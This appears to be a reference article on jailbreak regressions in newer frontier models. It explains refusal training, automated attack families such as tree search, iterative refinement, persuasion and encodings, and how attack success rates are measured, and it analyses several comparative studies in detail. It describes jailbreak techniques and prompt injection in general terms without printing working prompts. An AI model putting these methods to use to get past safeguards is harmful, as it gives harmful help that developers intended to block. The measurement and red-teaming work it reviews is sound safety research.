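# Regressions in jailbreak robustness in newer frontier AI models

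## What a jailbreak regression is and how it is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to give harmful help that its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak regression is a rise in jailbreak success from an older model or mode to its successor under comparable tests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reported one such case, in which automated attacks succeeded more often against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 than against its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.

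### How developers train a model to refuse

A model first learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of internet text. This stage does not teach it to refuse requests. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes the usual next steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a small, high-quality set of ideal answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The developer uses those predictions as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests by including refusals among the ideal answers and rewarding them during reinforcement learning.

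*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, gives a more detailed version. For o1 and o3, OpenAI attached its written content policy to a prompt and recorded a reasoning model's reasoning and answer. It then removed the policy from the prompt and trained the new model on that record, so that the model learned to recall the policy unaided. Afterwards, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for refusing correctly.

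Researchers have traditionally pursued safety mostly by training models to refuse, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026), but a growing body of work aims for safe and informative answers instead, because training centred on refusal can be brittle. Yuan and colleagues show o3 giving full technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the question reads like an engineering problem, but refusing a request for the same information when the wording hints at bad intent. OpenAI therefore changed the reward for GPT-5 to *h* × *s*, where *h* is a helpfulness score and *s* is a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because its helpfulness score is low. The model gets the most reward by giving whatever part of the answer is safe, or by declining with an explanation and an alternative. A model trained this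 way will reply to some prompts that its predecessor refused, and many of those replies will be harmless.

NIST gives two broad reasons jailbreaks written by hand get past this training. Some set two trained behaviors against each other, such as following the user's instructions and refusing requests. Others put the request in a form that the model can interpret but that its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language.

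### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and changed permissions

In NIST's scheme, a jailbreak is an attack by the user, who wants the harmful output and types the prompt. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads. The user is often the victim, for instance when the planted text makes an assistant send private data elsewhere. The two weaknesses need separate tests because a model that has learned to ignore instructions in a web page may still comply with harmful requests from its user.

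Writers do not use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" consistently. The programmer and writer Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He also objected that *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy, classified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", though it still uses "direct prompt injection" loosely in places. Below, "prompt injection" always means instructions hidden in material that the model reads.

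A developer can also decide to allow something it used to forbid. OpenAI did so when it introduced new training for GPT-5. Under the old policy on wrongdoing, the model was meant to refuse any prompt that sought anything close to advice or instructions. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, so the model may give a broad overview of well-known car-theft methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 records a similar decision to let the model help any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. One can reasonably think the new permissions unwise, but that is a disagreement about policy, not robustness. If a tester scores such answers by the older rule, the new model will appear easier to jailbreak even though no one has bypassed its safeguards.

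### What counts as a successor

The clearest case is a new generation, such as GPT-5 after GPT-4o, where the developer may have changed the architecture, training data and safety method together. A point release is a minor version of an existing model, such as 5.1 after 5. A new mode adds a way to use a model, such as speech, images or control of a web browser, without changing the model's name. In that case, the new mode is compared with the older one, usually typed text, and both may be available at the same time.

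The line between a generation and a point release is partly a matter of naming. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Over Time*, borrow the software engineering terms "upgrade", for a significant version change, and "update", for a smaller change within a version. They class one dated release of GPT-3.5 as an upgrade on the release before it, though many users would regard the two as the same model. They also point out that OpenAI makes some updates without announcing them, so a model can change without a tester knowing. For that reason, they repeated part of their testing every week.

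### The model and its deployed safeguards

The company behind a chatbot usually adds safeguards to the model, including a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), filters that check inputs or outputs, and monitoring that can lead to a ban. A developer can change these deployed safeguards without retraining the model.

Anthropic sells one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both have the same weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. An attack could therefore fail against Fable 5.1 and succeed against Mythos 5.1 even though the underlying model is the same. Anthropic also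 found that the safety instructions in its website's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

Outside testers mostly reach a model through an API, the interface that lets other software send it prompts. Franco tested this way without modeling the safeguards of a finished product, and expects that those safeguards would lower the success rates. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, add that they could not see training or any moderation layer through the API, so they could not tell which part of the system caused their results to change between generations.

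### The attack families

The tests repeatedly use four families of attack. In tree search, or TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), a second language model, the attacker, writes several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and writes new variations of those that drew the most promising replies. In iterative refinement, or PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the attacker model revises the prompt in response to the target's last refusal, up to a set number of rounds. One-shot persuasion, or PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts), rewrites the request once, for example with an appeal to authority or a hypothetical setting, and does not use the target's reply to revise it. Static disguise applies a fixed change to the request, such as an encoding, a cipher or a ready-made template.

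TAP and PAIR are adaptive attacks because they change the prompt based on the target's replies. In a fixed-prompt test, the tester gives every model the same stored set of prompts.

### Attack success rate and its two parts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as having produced harmful output. The judge can be a person, a model or a panel. Franco counts one harmful request put through one attack from start to finish as one attempt, so a single PAIR attempt can contain many prompts.

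An attempt can fail because the model gives no answer, or because it answers harmlessly. The response rate is the share of attempts to which the model gives any answer, and conditional ASR is the share of answered attempts that the judge counts as harmful. An unanswered attempt cannot yield harmful output, so the number of answered attempts cancels when the two are multiplied:

ASR = (answered ÷ attempts) × (harmful ÷ answered) = response rate × conditional ASR

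Take an invented case in which a tester makes 1,000 attacks on each of two models.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answered | 500 | 800 |
| Harmful | 50 | 80 |
| Response rate | 50% | 80% |
| Conditional ASR | 10% | 10% |
| ASR | 5% | 8% |

The new model gives the attacker 80 harmful answers, up from 50 with the old model, so this is a jailbreak regression by the definition above. The entire increase comes from the higher response rate. If the new model had still answered only 500 attempts and given 80 harmful answers, its ASR would also be 8%, but its conditional ASR would have risen to 16%. In that case, the model would decline as often as before, and the increase would come from a larger share of its answers being harmful.

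Even with the rate unchanged at 10%, the new model may resist individual requests better or worse than the old one did, because the two models answered different sets of attempts. Suppose the new model answers the same 500 attempts as the old one and 300 more. If 20 of its harmful answers fall among the shared 500 and 60 among the other 300, its rate is 4% on the shared attempts, down from the old model's 10%, and 20% on the rest. The overall rate is still 10%, so only a request-by-request comparison would reveal these changes.

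The result also depends on what the tester counts as an answer. Franco counts any non-empty reply, so written refusals count as answers and lower conditional ASR. Ford and colleagues asked human raters to flag every reply in which the model declined entirely, so those replies can be excluded. If 300 of the new model's 800 answers in the table were written refusals, excluding them would put its response rate at 50% and its conditional ASR at 16% but would not change its ASR.

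### What a fair comparison holds equal

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of ASRs do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability of success. Two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of probability and the test measures it accurately. They note that nobody would compare two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another, yet jailbreak studies make comparisons of that sort. A valid comparison between an old model and its successor depends on five things.

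Both models must be given the same requests, and the requests must be ones that both ought to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" prompts about political activity from a published test and judged that complying with only one of them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Prompts in different modes can have the same content even when their wording has to differ. Ford and colleagues, for example, paired each prompt that included an image with a text-only equivalent.

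The attacker should also be the same for each model tested. In an adaptive attack the prompts diverge after the first reply, so the tester has to hold constant the model that writes them and any scorer that guides it. Franco could not fully do this. The campaign against Fable 5.1 came some months after the others and used a newer attacker model. A stronger attacker would raise the measured ASR even if the target had not changed, so Franco treats the direction of the difference as better supported than its size.

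The number of tries strongly affects the measured success rate. If a request has probability *p* of success on a single try, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A request with a 1% chance of success per try will therefore succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published comparison of two attack methods had sampled 392 responses per request for one method and only one for the other. Similarly, testing an old model once per request and a new one many times would make the new model look less robust even if the two were equally robust.

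Using the same judge for both models is necessary but may not be enough, because the judge can make different mistakes on each model's output. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful output half the time and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's outputs correctly, yet the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful outputs and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% of the second system's harmful outputs and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target model, which few jailbreak studies do.

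The remaining condition is the model's settings, which include the system prompt, the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Chouldechova and colleagues tried 49 combinations of settings on two versions of Llama 2, an older model from Meta. The success rate on a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. When they counted a request as successful if any of 49 tries worked, the rate rose with temperature, because higher temperatures gave more requests a small chance of success instead of almost none. A tester who allows repeated tries and leaves each model on its default temperature may therefore record a difference between models that comes from their settings.

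## Old and new models given the same prompts

A tester can look for a jailbreak regression by giving the same prompts to a model and its successor. Ford and colleagues did this for Appen, a company that supplies human-labelled data to AI developers. Their February 2026 study covers two generations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models gave harmful answers more often than the older ones, while the Mistral and Alibaba models improved.

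### The Appen study

Twenty-six experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote the 726 prompts. Half were text only and half combined text with a picture. The red teamers sought help with illegal activity in 334 prompts, unethical behaviour in 256 and disinformation in 136. Their most common strategy, used in 254 prompts, was to give the model a role to play or an imaginary scenario. In other prompts, they gave a respectable reason for the request or pressed the model not to refuse. In the picture prompts, the harmful part could be in the accompanying text, in the picture itself or in words written inside the picture.

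In Phase 1, the testers sent every prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus. In Phase 2, they sent the same prompts to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Each model answered each prompt once, for 2,904 answers per phase. Raters scored the answers from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful") without knowing which model had written them, for a total of 82,256 ratings across both phases.

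| Older → newer model | ASR, all prompts | ASR, picture prompts | ASR, text prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 0.19 → 0.27 | 0.09 → 0.27 | 0.30 → 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09 → 0.19 | 0.05 → 0.19 | 0.12 → 0.20 |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 0.62 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.50 | 0.63 → 0.60 |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 0.39 → 0.34 | 0.47 → 0.35 | 0.31 → 0.33 |

Ford and colleagues also publish their counts of ratings. Dividing the number of ratings of 2 or higher by the total closely reproduces their overall figures. An ASR of 0.27 therefore means that 27% of individual ratings indicated at least mild harm, which is slightly different from 27% of prompts having worked.

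GPT's overall eight-point rise in ASR came entirely from the picture prompts. ASR rose 18 points on pictures (about 65 of 363 prompts) and fell four points on text (about 15 of 363), so a text-only test would have shown a small improvement. GPT-4o had been much harder to jailbreak with pictures than with text, while GPT-5 was about equally easy to jailbreak with either. Claude's ASR rose in both modes, again more on pictures.

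The drops for the other two families are harder to interpret as progress between generations, because Pixtral Large is a bigger model than Pixtral 12B, and Qwen Omni belongs to a different product line from Qwen VL Plus. Both newer models were still easier to jailbreak than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Whether the Appen result holds up

The ASR gives the same weight to a "mildly harmful" answer, which the rating scale describes as having minor, negligible impact, as to one that could do irreversible damage. The table below uses the published counts to apply stricter thresholds, showing the share of ratings at or above each level of harm.

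| Lowest rating counted | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, mildly harmful | 19.2% | 26.6% | 10.7% | 19.1% |
| 3, moderately harmful | 15.2% | 12.7% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| 4, very harmful | 9.4% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| 5, extremely harmful | 5.2% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o overall only if mildly harmful responses count as successful jailbreaks. "Mildly harmful" ratings rose from 4% of the total for GPT-4o to 14% for GPT-5, and "moderately harmful" ones from 5.8% to 7.2%, while the two most serious ratings became rarer. Claude's regression is smaller at stricter thresholds, but it disappears only when the most extreme rating is the only one counted. The evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became easier to jailbreak is therefore stronger than the evidence that GPT-5 did, even though GPT-5 had the higher attack success rate.

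Some of the mild ratings may not reflect jailbreaks. One sample prompt in the disinformation category asks the model to turn a political meme into a paragraph that would persuade a friend to support a candidate. A rater may dislike the result, but writing it doesn't necessarily break the developer's rules.

The counts combine picture and text prompts, so they do not establish whether GPT-5's rise on pictures would survive a stricter threshold. Ford and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the full five-point scale. In that model, the estimated odds of a higher harm rating were about four times as great for GPT-5 as for GPT-4o on picture prompts, and about half as great on text prompts. For Claude, the odds roughly tripled on picture prompts, while the two versions' margins of error overlap on text prompts. These estimates support the regression on pictures, but a standard model of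 this kind assumes that the odds change by the same factor at every level of harm. GPT's overall counts do not fit that assumption, since mild harm rose and serious harm fell. The fitting software also stopped before finding the best estimates, as the paper acknowledges. The ASRs come directly from the ratings, so they do not depend on this model.

A change of raters could have produced part of the increase. Seventeen people rated the Phase 1 answers and 12 rated the Phase 2 answers, so the average number of ratings per answer fell from about 16 to 12. Fewer ratings make a result noisier but don't bias it. The change in who did the rating matters more. The two groups probably shared no members, since a separate analysis of refusals lists 29 participants, the sum of 17 and 12. If the second group was more willing to call an answer mildly harmful, the ASR would have risen even with no change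 in the models.

There is some evidence against a general shift of that kind. The share of "mildly harmful" ratings fell slightly between the two Qwen models, from 7.8% to 7.0%, even though their raters changed too. The change of raters may still have affected GPT-5's ratings more. Raters agreed exactly on GPT-5's answers 62% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-4o, and across all the models they disagreed most often over whether to give a 1 or a 2, which determines whether an answer counts towards the ASR. The second group could have settled this by also rating a sample of the Phase 1 answers.

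The paper also contains two sets of Phase 1 figures. Its main text gives GPT-4o an ASR of 0.067 on pictures and 0.043 on text, whereas the table of results gives 0.09 and 0.30. If 0.043 were correct, GPT's ASR on text would have risen by about 22 points between generations, whereas the table shows it falling by four. The table is more credible, because it agrees with the counts of ratings and the paper uses its values when summarizing the changes between generations. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), which reported Phase 1 on its own, also gives GPT-4o similar figures of 0.08 and 0.30.

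The later paper's main text gives 0.067, "below 0.03" and 0.72 where it should give ASRs. These are probably Van Doren and Ford's statistical estimates of each system's probability of complying, which were 0.067 for GPT-4o, 0.028 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 0.715 for Pixtral 12B. Claude Sonnet 3.5's ASR also differs slightly between sources. It is 0.09 in the 2026 table but 0.11 in the 2025 paper and in the counts, so Claude's rise is between eight and ten points.

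On Ford and colleagues' numbers, Claude's low ASRs came mostly from answers that engaged with the prompt harmlessly. The paper attributes them to refusals and states that the Claude models refused most often in both phases, but its own data contradict this. In Phase 1, raters marked a complete refusal in 63% of ratings for GPT-4o and 13% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. In Phase 2, the figures were 40% for Qwen Omni and about 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A separate table of estimated refusal rates follows the same pattern, with GPT-4o refusing 83% of picture prompts and 40% of text prompts. GPT went from refusing more than any other model to refusing in 0.4% of ratings, which is one possible cause of its higher ASR.

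Every prompt in the study was a single message in US English with no follow-up, so the results do not cover attackers who keep arguing after a refusal. The pictures were all still images. The paper does not give the models' dated versions or settings, so the study would be hard to repeat exactly. The study also did not test the Sonnet models Anthropic released between 3.5 and 4.5, so the results cannot show when Claude's resistance began to fall.

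### Earlier comparisons of dated GPT versions

Well before GPT-5, researchers had found that resistance to jailbreaks could rise or fall between model versions. Liu and colleagues, who first posted their study in 2023 and later extended it to newer models, compared dated versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They used PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz, which randomly changes human-written jailbreak templates, and used GPT-4 as the judge.

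The paper's main measure is the rejection rate, the share of attempts that the model rejects, so a higher rate means a safer model. The paper calculates this rate for forbidden questions asked plainly and for the same questions under attack. It also reports the drop under attack as a proportion of the plain rate. This proportional drop can mislead when used to compare versions. The newer small Qwen models showed the largest proportional drops because they rejected so many plain questions, yet they still rejected more attacks than the older ones.

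Of the three GPT-3.5 versions, the one from November 2023 rejected the most prompts, both as plain questions and under attack. The January 2024 version that followed rejected fewer in both cases, a regression in jailbreak robustness. The November version was also the worst of the three at simple classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Liu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's new safety measures at the time raised the rejection rates but made classification worse, though they could not check this without access to OpenAI's training.

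The order was different for GPT-4. The oldest version tested, from June 2023, rejected only 53.7% of forbidden questions without an attack, and it did worst against PAIR and TAP. The January 2024 version resisted all three attacks best. The next version, from April 2024, was the weakest of the four against GPTFuzz. Among the three GPT-4o versions, the latest, from November 2024, resisted attacks best.

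Openly available models also gave mixed results. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model resisted GPTFuzz less well than its Llama 2 predecessor but resisted PAIR and TAP better. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 rejected more plain forbidden questions than earlier versions but fewer of the attacks, so testing it only with plain questions would have made it look safer than the models it replaced.

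It is not entirely clear whether Liu and colleagues gave every version the same jailbreak prompts. In their overview, they describe writing attacks with a separate model and then trying them on each version, but in their account of the jailbreak methods, the attacker revises its prompts in response to the target's output. If it did, the prompts would have differed between versions. The comparison is still useful because the questions and attack methods were the same throughout, but it may belong partly with the adaptive tests.

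Their weekly tests covered only classification tasks, because running every attack each week would have taken too long. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), a team that included some of the same researchers, repeated a range of jailbreak attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks for *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, later published as *JailbreakRadar*. On 16 February 2024, OpenAI switched the default GPT-3.5 from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 version. Popular jailbreak prompts from the internet then largely stopped working, as did most attacks that disguised the request with an encoding or a translation. The success rates of GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP stayed fairly steady. GPT-4 kept the same version throughout, and its results changed little, apart from small declines in the success of one internet prompt and one encoding.

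One study found a regression in the January version of GPT-3.5 and the other found an improvement, but they compared it with different earlier versions. The fortnightly tests followed the default model, which went directly from the June version to the January one, so they never included the November version, the most resistant of the three. The January version could therefore have been more resistant than the June version, which most users had before, but less resistant than the November one.

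### What stored prompts can show, and what they miss

When both models are given the same stored prompts, a difference in results cannot come from the attacker becoming more skilful between the two tests. The prompts are also easy to rerun, and the tester can compare the models' answers to each one. In the Appen study, this comparison showed that GPT's higher attack success rate came from picture prompts, which an overall figure would have hidden.

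The way a tester chooses prompts can bias the result in favour of the newer model. Suppose a model complies with each of 1,000 prompts 10% of the time. If a tester runs them all once and keeps the 100 or so that work, only about 10 of those will work on a second run of the same model. If the second run were on a new model that was no more robust, the drop would look like a great improvement. Ford and colleagues avoided this problem by using all 726 prompts in both phases.

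Stored prompts also become less informative once developers have trained against them. The internet prompts that Chu and colleagues used were among the most popular on a public website, so OpenAI could easily have collected them. In February 2024 these prompts became much less effective, while the adaptive attacks still worked. This would be expected if OpenAI had trained its model to recognise known prompts without making it much more robust in general, but broader safety training might also stop the crudest attacks first.

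Chu and colleagues found a similar split when they tested an external filter, Prompt-Guard, a small model from Meta that screens incoming prompts for signs of an attack. On average across eight target models, it cut the success rate of nearly all the attacks built on existing templates to zero. TAP writes its own prompts, and its success rate fell only from 0.64 to 0.59. A product with this filter would therefore score almost perfectly on a stored set of templates but remain vulnerable to TAP.

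Safety training can also have uneven effects. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen 2 model on about 20,000 safety examples. Its rejection rate rose from 16% to 91% against TAP, but only from 14% to 44% against GPTFuzz. A tester whose stored prompts all came from TAP would therefore find the trained model much more robust than a tester whose prompts all came from GPTFuzz.

Chu and colleagues also directly compared stored attacks with freshly written ones. They generated prompts against Vicuna, an open model with few safeguards, and sent them unchanged to other models. Separately, they used the same methods to write new prompts for each target. The table shows these results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alongside those for two kinds of attack that never adapt.

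| Attack | Prompts | ASR, GPT-3.5 | ASR, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular internet template | Fixed | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Standard encoding of the request | Fixed | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| PAIR | Stored, written against Vicuna | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| PAIR | Written for each target | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| TAP | Stored, written against Vicuna | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| TAP | Written for each target | 0.81 | 0.71 |

With stored PAIR prompts, GPT-4 appears about as robust as GPT-3.5. When PAIR wrote new prompts for each model, it succeeded 18 points more often against GPT-4, a regression that the stored prompts did not reveal. With TAP, however, GPT-4 was more robust by the same margin whether the prompts were stored or new. Among the fixed attacks, GPT-4 resisted the popular template far better than GPT-3.5 but was more vulnerable to the encoded requests, which Chu and colleagues attribute to its greater ability to read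 them. Whether a stored set showed progress or a regression would therefore depend on whether it contained mostly templates or mostly encoded requests.

A higher ASR on stored prompts is therefore stronger evidence of a regression than a lower ASR is of an improvement. If old prompts work better on a new model, attackers can benefit without any new skill, and the increase came despite any training against those prompts, which should have lowered the ASR. A lower ASR may mean that the model is more robust, or only that it has been trained to recognise the prompts in the set. In the Appen study, OpenAI is unlikely to have trained GPT-5 on the test prompts, because it released the model before Van Doren and Ford published the Phase 1 results. But the prompts used common strategies, and GPT-5's slightly better score on text could reflect training against those strategies. To find out, a tester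 would need to let the attacker write new prompts for each model.

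## Automated attacks run afresh against each version

A tester can avoid stale prompts by having an attacker model write new ones for every test. Franco, head of the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) in Turin, did this with three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and the newest gave harmful answers most often. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of openly available models, and found the third easier to jailbreak than either the second or the fourth.

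### The AI4I study of three Claude models

Franco started with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, cybersecurity and child safety. An attacker model with its refusals removed tried every request on every target using two methods, one-shot persuasion and a tree search of up to three rounds. AI4I's *Jailbreaks and frontier models* (2026) dates the first results, for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, to 15 June 2026. Franco added Fable 5.1 some months later.

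During each attack, a fast scoring model flagged apparent successes. Franco then gave the flagged answers to five judge models, each from a different company, and counted an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four rated the answer harmful. An earlier version of the study had used three judges and required two votes, but one of the three rated almost every answer harmful, so one more vote was enough. With the new panel, the number of confirmed jailbreaks across all attacks fell from 1,620 to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and from 702 to 620 for Fable 5.

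| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Persuasion attacks succeeded 33 times against Fable 5 and 597 times against Fable 5.1, while tree search successes rose from 393 to 685. Persuasion accounted for about two-thirds of the combined increase. It worked almost as often as tree search against Fable 5.1, though it takes fewer resources.

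The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 has some outside support. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the security firm 0DIN found 91 known jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8 and 11 that worked on Fable 5, though a suspension of access cut the Fable 5 tests short.

Franco also tried static disguises, making nearly 47,000 attempts per model. They succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of the time on Fable 5. Testing with a stored set of such disguises would have made both models look almost perfectly robust.

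The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 varied by category. Under tree search, the attack success rate rose from 2.9% to 11.3% on criminal and economic requests, and from 3.4% to 9.1% on requests about physical safety. Persuasion attacks succeeded most often on psychological manipulation requests, at a rate of 45.6% against Fable 5.1.

Child safety was the exception. Tree search succeeded on 76 of about 750 child-safety requests against Fable 5 and 41 against Fable 5.1, a fall from 10.2% to 5.5%. Franco treats this as evidence that targeted repairs work. But persuasion successes rose from one to 34, so the total number of harmful answers across the two attacks barely changed, from 77 to 75.

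### How much of the rise comes from answering more

Fable 5.1 answered more of the attacks than Fable 5 did. Across both attacks, Opus 4.8 gave some reply to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. Franco gives the conditional ASR for each attack, so dividing ASR by conditional ASR gives each attack's response rate.

| Attack and model | Response rate | Conditional ASR | ASR |
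|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, Opus 4.8 | 84% | 10.13% | 8.52% |
| Tree search, Fable 5 | 52% | 9.74% | 5.02% |
| Tree search, Fable 5.1 | 73% | 12.07% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion, Opus 4.8 | 98% | 3.07% | 3.00% |
| Persuasion, Fable 5 | 61% | 0.69% | 0.42% |
| Persuasion, Fable 5.1 | 80% | 9.50% | 7.63% |

If Fable 5 had answered tree-search attacks as often as Fable 5.1 did, and its share of harmful answers had stayed the same, its ASR would have risen from about 5.0% to 7.1%. By this calculation, answering more often accounts for about 2.0 points of the 3.7-point rise, and a larger share of harmful answers accounts for the other 1.7. Changing the share of harmful answers (the conditional ASR) first attributes 2.5 points to answering more often and 1.2 to the larger harmful share. Either way, the higher response rate accounts for more than half of the rise.

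For persuasion, the same calculation attributes only 0.1 of the 7.2-point rise to answering more often. Reversing the order increases that share to 1.8 points, but a higher conditional ASR still accounts for about three-quarters of the rise. Franco therefore interprets the persuasion result as a real loss of robustness and the tree-search result as largely an effect of fewer refusals.

His figures don't support his claim that the models differ under persuasion "among prompts they all answered", because the models answered different sets of attempts. Fable 5.1 answered about 1,500 more persuasion attempts than Fable 5, so in principle all 597 of its harmful answers could have been to requests that Fable 5 left unanswered.

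Opus 4.8 provides a better check because it answered nearly every persuasion attempt. Declining more often therefore cannot explain why it gave fewer than half as many harmful answers as Fable 5.1.

### Whether a filter left the replies empty

Franco counts an attempt as unanswered only when the reply is empty. A model that declines usually writes a refusal, so thousands of empty replies suggest that something outside the model stopped many of the answers. Fable 5 comes with safety classifiers, separate systems that can block a request or cut off an answer. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, the result is a normal response with no content. The request goes to another model, such as Opus 4.8, only if the developer has set this up. Franco's software would probably have recorded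 such a block as an empty reply.

The subjects named by Anthropic's classifiers are too narrow to easily explain all the empty replies. In June, those subjects were cybersecurity, biology, work on competing AI models and attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. Fable 5 left 44% of attempts unanswered. About 725 of Franco's 7,826 requests fell under cybersecurity, so blocking all of them would account for only nine of those 44 percentage points. However, the classifiers could also block a request without naming a subject, and by November Anthropic had added a category for general harms.

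A model can also return nothing without a classifier being involved. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* has a section on empty responses that end normally. Opus 4.8 left 9% of attempts unanswered, although it is not on the November list of models with these classifiers. A classifier could still have been responsible, because Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that cut off Claude 4 and later models when the API streams an answer. Each response carries a code that distinguishes a classifier's refusal from a normal ending, so Franco's logs might show which occurred if the gateway he used to reach the models passed that code on.

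The source of the empty replies matters because Anthropic changed its filters between the two rounds of testing. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that loosening the biology filter in August reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. With Fable 5.1, the company aimed to block fewer harmless requests, and *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer such blocks in cybersecurity. Part of the higher response rate may therefore come from looser filters rather than a change in what the model itself would answer.

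Looser cybersecurity filters cannot explain much of the rise in successful persuasion attacks. Only nine of the 597 successes against Fable 5.1 involved cybersecurity, while 160 involved criminal and economic requests and 112 involved ethical and social ones, such as hate speech.

### The change of attacker

The study's main weakness is that it used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco attacked the earlier two with a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. For Fable 5.1 he switched to a modified version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B, because the first attacker was no longer the strongest available. He gives three reasons to doubt that a stronger attacker explains the whole difference.

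Franco argues that a stronger attacker should help about equally with every attack, whereas the observed gap was 16-fold under persuasion and "exactly zero" under tree search once he counted only answered attempts. Neither figure matches his tables. The persuasion gap was 18-fold, or 14-fold among answered attempts. The tree-search rates among answered attempts were 9.74% and 12.07%, based on about 4,000 and 5,700 attempts, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is still much larger under persuasion, but there is little reason to expect a stronger attacker to help equally with both attacks. Persuasion gives the attacker one chance to write a good prompt, while tree search lets a weaker attacker make up for poor first attempts by trying again with feedback. A better attacker could therefore help more with persuasion, as in Franco's results.

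He next cites the fall in child-safety jailbreaks under tree search, since a stronger attacker should not make a target look safer. He writes that exposure "more than halved", but a fall from 76 to 41 is 46%. The fall suggests that something other than the attacker's strength changed, but the new attacker could still have raised the results in other categories by a large amount. Under persuasion, the child-safety results rose as well.

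Franco also notes that the two attackers come from the same family and are similar in size, at 32 and 27 billion parameters. But size is a poor guide to skill when one model is newer. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that an attacker's average success rate rises linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and that success also depends on the gap between the attacker's capability and the target's. If so, comparing the two attackers requires knowing how much more capable the newer Qwen model is, which parameter counts don't measure.

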